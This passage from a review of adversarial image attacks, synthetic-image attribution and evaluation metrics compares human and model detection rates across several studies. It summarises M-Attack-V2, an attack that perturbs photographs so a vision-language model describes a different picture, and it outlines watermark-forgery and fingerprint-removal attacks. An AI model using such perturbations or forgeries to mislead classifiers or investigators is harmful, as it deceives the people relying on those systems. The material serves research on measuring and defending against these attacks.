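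A fixed list also goes out of date with each new generator. *WILD* (2025), a collection of test images, therefore includes ten well-known commercial generators for training and ten others that stand in for unfamiliar ones. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) addresses cases where an investigator has a few samples from a new generator. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) needs only one picture per generator, which it stores in a database and compares with the suspect image. It reached a mean average precision of 53.3%, on a scale where 100% means that every matching picture ranks above all the others. That could help an investigator narrow down the possible generators, but it is not accurate enough to settle which one made the image. The method's resistance to compression is reported only for JPEG qualities down to 85, which is much milder than the damage in Mou and colleagues' test.

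An investigator who suspects a particular generator and has a copy of it can test it. *Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (2023) describes a search for the input that makes the generator reproduce the suspect picture as closely as possible. A generator should reproduce its own pictures with less error than other pictures. *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (2024) points out that the search is harder for diffusion models, because the user can choose settings such as the sampling procedure and the investigator does not know which ones were used.

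### Whether the tools identify the attacker

Even if an investigator correctly names the generator behind a fake portrait, any of its users could have made the picture, and there may be a million of them. If the generator is a commercial service, the company may keep records that link the picture to an account, and the investigator could ask for them. An open model that runs on the attacker's own computer may leave no such records.

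DARPA reasoned that an unusual tool would reveal more about its owner than a popular one. This makes sense, but these methods have the least training data for rare tools. A method that chooses from a fixed list of generators will attribute an image from an unlisted generator to one on the list, and compression may make an image from a common generator look unfamiliar. An investigator could mistake either result for evidence of who was responsible.

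A careful attacker can also plant false evidence. *SPRINT* (2025) describes generator fingerprints as extremely brittle against someone who knows how the fingerprinting works, and considers both removal and forgery. It bases the check on a secret, so the attacker cannot see the task the investigator's software will perform. On face images, this method identified the right generator out of 12 in 99.17% of cases and held the success rate of both attacks to 1% or less. It did almost as well on six closely related versions of one generator. These tests used fixed pools of generators, so they do not show how the method would handle one from outside the pool.

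Watermarks have a similar weakness. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes attacks that copy a legitimate source's mark onto another picture, so an investigator who trusted the mark would blame the wrong source. In one, the attacker recovers the random noise that a marked picture was generated from, then uses it to generate a new picture with the same mark. Another attack needs only one marked picture.

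A recovered toolchain is therefore more useful for linking images than for identifying who made them. If two fake accounts use portraits with similar fingerprints, investigators have reason to compare the accounts' posting times, payment details and login addresses. Those records can lead to a person, and the fingerprint helps investigators decide which accounts to check first.

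## Measuring whether an attack or a defence works

An attack or a defence is harder to test than a fingerprinting method. Researchers can check a fingerprinting method because they know which generator made each test picture, but the result of an attack or a defence depends on the observer. Machine-centric and human-centric attacks each have a usual score, which covers only one kind of observer.

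For machine-centric attacks, the attack success rate is the share of images that the model got right before the attack and gets wrong afterwards. In a targeted attack, only the label the attacker wants counts as a success. For untargeted attacks, the success rate is tied to robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

A classifier that is right about 90% of unaltered images and loses 30% of those to an attack has a robust accuracy of 63%.

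Success is harder to define for a model that answers in sentences. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, which perturbs a photograph so that a vision-language model describes a different picture. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 60 of 100 images against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as judged by a language model. Counting keywords for the other picture instead gave a success rate of 69% if a quarter of them had to appear in the answer, and 20% if all of them did.

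The usual score for human-centric attacks is detection accuracy, the share of pictures that people correctly call genuine or fake. This score doesn't show whether a detector would have stopped a picture before anyone saw it, just as an attack's success rate against a model doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the attack.

### Whether a small norm hides a change

Papers on machine-centric attacks usually report a perturbation budget next to the success rate, and the budget stands in for the missing viewer.

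Zhao and colleagues also tested their attack on people. Participants saw 50 images in random order, half of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They identified 42% of the altered images at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the images pass a human check at the larger budget.

Participants called only 2% of the clean images perturbed in the 16/255 test and 6.9% in the 8/255 test, so they rarely gave that answer without good reason. Their average responses at 16/255 give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.85. An observer with the same sensitivity but no bias towards either answer would catch about 82% of the altered images and wrongly flag 18% of the clean ones. Much of the 58% miss rate therefore reflects the participants' caution, which a company could reduce by telling its reviewers to flag anything doubtful.

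In a larger survey, people noticed changes more easily. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others altered with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but spotted more than half of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

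The gap between 27.4% and over 80% at the same budget has several possible causes. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants examples of altered and unaltered pictures beforehand, and each participant saw the same bird five times, so they could compare the pictures. In addition, four-fifths of the images were altered, compared with half in Zhao and colleagues' study. Redgrave and Czajka give the false-alarm rate only in a chart. A hit rate of 80% would correspond to a d′ of 2.1 if the false-alarm rate were 10%, but only 0.8 if it were 50%.

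The norm is also a poor guide to visibility. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack. They were told, falsely, that exactly half were altered, and were asked to pick the 20 most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack and 54% from SSA-CWA, although SSA-CWA made slightly larger changes by the L2 norm. For M-Attack-V2 and its predecessor, the figures were 32% and 30%. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the four percentages must average 50%, so they can be used to rank the attacks but not to measure how visible each one is.

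In *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), an attack with no limit on how far a pixel value may move was much harder to see than one with a limit. The IAP attack alters a square patch that covers 14% of the picture. It places the patch where the image matters to the classifier but has enough texture to hide a change, and it keeps each pixel's basic colour. The comparison method, MPGD, runs PGD inside a patch with a limit of 16/255 on pixel changes. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning each saw 20 pairs of an original image and its altered version. They correctly picked out the altered image in 94.5% of the MPGD pairs but only 4.2% of the IAP pairs.

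The 4.2% is probably somewhat too low as a measure of what people could see, because participants who were unsure could answer that both images looked clean rather than guess. No pair consisted of two clean images, so the test also lacked the usual check for false alarms.

| Test | Budget | Altered images that people identified | Clean images that people called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, single images | 16/255 | 42% | 2% |
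| Zhao and colleagues, single images | 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Redgrave and Czajka, single images | 8/255 | Over 80% | Shown only in a chart |
| Dutta and Zhang, MPGD pairs | 16/255, inside a patch | 94.5% | No pairs of clean images |
| Dutta and Zhang, IAP pairs | None, inside a patch | 4.2% | No pairs of clean images |

The choice of budget can also determine which defence looks best. Redgrave and Czajka propose a form of adversarial training that leaves the important parts of each training picture unaltered. The table shows the accuracy of one network design, ResNet-50, on the bird photographs.

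| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.6% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Redgrave and Czajka's method, with computed maps of the important parts | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.7% | 1.6% |

An attacker can defeat the ordinary network by changing each pixel value by one step (1/255), which people almost always miss. Redgrave and Czajka's method does much better than standard adversarial training against that attack, but worse at 8/255. They argue that attacks limited to small changes deserve more attention because people can catch larger ones. This argument favours their own method, but it is reasonable where somebody looks at the images. An attacker has no reason to stop at 1/255 if nobody does.

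### Mistakes that people share with the model

Robust accuracy keeps the original label as the reference answer after the attack, which assumes that people still see the same object.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, questions this for the standard budget of 8/255. The note began as a defence of a classifier Fort had helped design, which combines answers from many layers of a network. Another team had reported an attack that reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Their code ran the attack for up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the largest change grew from 8/255 in the first round to about 16/255 in the second and 24/255 in the third, and could reach 160/255. The other team acknowledged the mistake. With the correct limit,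 Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% for a stronger version of the defence.

Some of the correctly limited attacks that still succeeded also seemed to change what people saw. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two altered photographs and a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience called a house a road, as the classifier did, and they consistently called the sea a mountain. Two pictures are very little evidence, especially when the audience had to choose from a short list and there is no report of how they would have labelled the originals. But if such cases are common, benchmarks are counting some judgements that people share with the model as errors.

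In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with AutoAttack at 8/255 and had people label those that fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that roughly one picture in ten in the attacked test set no longer fits its original label, so people would get only about 90% right. They also predict that robust accuracy would rise with larger models and more training data, then level off near 90%.

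Their best model had a robust accuracy of 74%, about the same as the leader on RobustBench today. If 10 of every 100 attacked pictures have an invalid label, and all 10 are among the 26 counted as errors, excluding them raises the accuracy to 74 out of 90, or 82%. That correction is too generous because it excludes invalid labels only from the model's errors. The model may also have kept the original label on pictures that people now see differently, as with the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited, and the usual scoring counts those answers as correct. A fair correction would require people to relabel every attacked picture.

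As defences improve, the attacks that still work may be more likely to change what people see, because perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks affect people's judgements much more than those computed on ordinary networks.

### When fakes are rare

Detection accuracy has a different weakness because it depends on the mix of pictures in the test. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, 161 people each judged eight portraits, and three-quarters of the portraits were AI-generated. They correctly identified 54.35% of the AI portraits and wrongly flagged 20.19% of the human-made ones, which gives an accuracy of 61%. Someone who always answered "AI" would have scored 75%. The same two rates would give an accuracy of 67% if half the portraits were AI-generated, and 80% if only 1% were.

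Anyone who acts on an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be right. If a share π of the pictures is fake, and H and F are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, then

P(fake, given an alarm) = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F].

The adults who judged Kim and Kim's portraits flagged 84.7% of the fakes and 14.3% of the photographs as fake. Suppose an editor with the same rates receives 10,000 portraits, of which 100 are fake. The editor flags about 85 of the fakes and 1,416 of the 9,900 genuine portraits. Only about 6% of the flagged portraits are fake, although the editor judges 86% of all the portraits correctly. In a test with equal numbers of fakes and photographs, 86% of the portraits flagged by the same editor would be fake.

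The calculation is simpler with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by H/F, which is 5.9 for this editor. The starting odds are 1 to 99, so the alarm raises them to about 6 to 99. The table compares several observers, including the participants in the large experiment by Kamali and colleagues. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reports that these participants correctly identified 76% of synthetic photographs and 74% of authentic ones.

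| Observers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | H/F | Alarms that are right if 1% of pictures are fake or altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim's participants | 84.7% | 14.3% | 5.9 | 5.6% |
| Kamali and colleagues' participants | 76% | 26% | 2.9 | 2.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues' participants, 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 21 | 17.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' participants, 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 4.0 | 3.9% |

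The people looking for perturbations at 16/255 had half the hit rate of Kim and Kim's participants, but each of their alarms would be three times as likely to be right. The tasks were different, so this does not show that they were better observers. However, alarms can be useful despite a low hit rate if false alarms are even rarer.

Catching more fakes would barely raise the share of the editor's alarms that are correct. Even if the editor caught every fake, that share would be only 6.6% at the same false-alarm rate. To reach 50% at the present hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 14.3% to about 0.9%. An editor who was no better at telling real pictures from fakes could also reach 50% by flagging only the most suspicious pictures, but would then catch only about 23% of the fakes. These figures assume that people behave the same way when fakes are rare as they do in a test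 where half the pictures are fake.

Small tests cannot measure such low false-alarm rates. GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest-scoring model in the study by Kim and colleagues, wrongly flagged one photograph out of 66, a rate of 1.5% with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04% to 8.2%. If 1% of pictures were fake, anywhere from about 10% to 96% of its alarms could therefore be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.9%, a tester needs roughly 330 genuine pictures with no false alarms.

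### Testing whether an altered image passes as real

Some attacks do not use a pixel budget, and researchers call their results unrestricted adversarial examples. An attacker might repaint a background wall, which changes many pixel values greatly but may look natural. Without a norm to rely on, researchers have to ask people whether the images look altered.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) offer a procedure for testing whether people notice that images have been altered. Participants first take a colour-blindness test and show that they understand the task. They then rate 50 unaltered and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), along with six images included to check their attention. They are not asked to compare any image with its original. Of the 599 people invited to the six experiments, 346 remained in the final data. An 18-minute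 study of one attack costs about £215.

An ordinary significance test would be the wrong way to analyse the ratings. It can show that altered images look different, but if it finds no difference, the reason may be that too few people took part. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that

|average rating of altered images − average rating of real images| ≤ 0.2.

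None of the six attacks passed. The table also gives the share of images on which each attack fooled the model, an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | Main technique | Fooled the model | Altered images, average rating | Real images, average rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
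| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the permitted difference. The choice of model may partly explain this, since a network trained to resist attacks probably forces the attacker to make larger changes. Still, papers on earlier attacks had described them as invisible to people.

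Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the model does not correlate with how well it escapes people's notice, but their figures suggest a trade-off. The most and least successful attacks were also the most and least visible. The rank correlation between success and the gap is 0.71, though with only six attacks that could easily be chance.

The ratings of real images also varied, from 0.59 to 1.03, although the images came from the same collection. People trusted them less when the altered images in the same session were harder to spot. A rating of −0.5 in one study therefore can't be compared directly with −0.5 in another, and every study needs its own unaltered images.

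M-Attack-V2 is visible by the same standard. At 16/255, people called 42% of its images perturbed, compared with 2% of clean ones, and that 40-percentage-point gap would fail any strict equivalence test.

A perceptual distance would be cheaper than a panel of people. Unlike a norm, it is meant to give more weight to the changes that people notice. Dutta and Zhang's attack uses a simple one, roughly

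D(x, x′) = average of |x − x′| / (σ + λ),

where σ measures how much neighbouring pixels vary and λ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A change therefore counts for less in textured areas. More elaborate measures, such as LPIPS, compare how a trained network represents the two images internally. LPIPS and SSIM both rated IAP patches as closer to the original than MPGD patches, in agreement with the 28 participants.

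Such measures do much worse on single images. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of them with people's ratings. The best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with those ratings, and the correlation was close to zero for three of the six attacks.

Measures that compare whole collections of images did no better. Their combined score ranked Natural Color Fool first, although it was the most visible attack. Sample size may partly explain this. One of these measures, the Fréchet distance, tends to be too high for small collections. The comparison used only successful attacks, which left about 2,700 images for Natural Color Fool and about 240 for AdvPP, which received the worst Fréchet distance.

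Fazlija and colleagues also tried a vision-language model, GPT-4o, as a substitute for people. It flagged most images from four of the attacks, for under $5 per attack, but on average it rated AdvPP's images as real, while people rated them as modified. A model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might do better. But using any model to predict what people will notice about an attack on another model assumes that models and people respond alike, which is what the test is supposed to check.

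### A form for both observers

The form below would let a reader compare the two observers for either family of attack, as long as both observers answer the same question about the same files.

| Entry | For the model | For people |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The permitted answers | The same answers, plus "none of these"; a separate group judges whether the image is altered |
| Reference answer | What the original shows, or how the picture was made | The same |
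| Images | Unaltered, attacked, and with random noise of the same size | The same files, with no person seeing two versions of one picture |
| Size of the change | The budget, and the largest change measured in the saved file | Whether viewers could compare the image with the original |
| Time and attempts | How many tries the attacker had | The time limit, and the typical time people took |
| Sample | The number of images, and the models with their versions | The number of people invited, excluded and kept, and of judgements per image |
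| Mix | The share of altered or fake images | The same, and what participants knew about it |
| Result | Hit and false-alarm rates or accuracy, with intervals | The same |

Measuring the change in the saved file would have exposed the coding error that Fort found. A synthetic portrait has no original, so the controls are genuine photographs with similar framing and lighting, and the entries for the size of the change are left blank.

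The most important results are the joint counts, which cannot be calculated from separate averages. As an invented example, suppose a team attacks 200 photographs at 8/255, and ten people label each version without a time limit. Here, "people" means the majority of the ten.

| Version | Both right | Only the model errs | Only people err | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 186 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
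| Random noise | 180 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacked | 70 | 106 | 4 | 20 |

Robust accuracy, usually the only figure reported, is 37% here (74 of 200). In the joint counts, people gave a different label to 24 attacked pictures but to only 5 with random noise, so the attack changed what some of the pictures showed. The team should look at those 24 before calling anyone's answer wrong. They should also check how often people and the model chose the same new label in the 20 cases where both changed from the original.

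A company that lets the model decide alone would plan for all 126 of the model's errors. If its staff also labelled every picture, as carefully as the ten volunteers did, the company could expect them to expose 106 of those errors.
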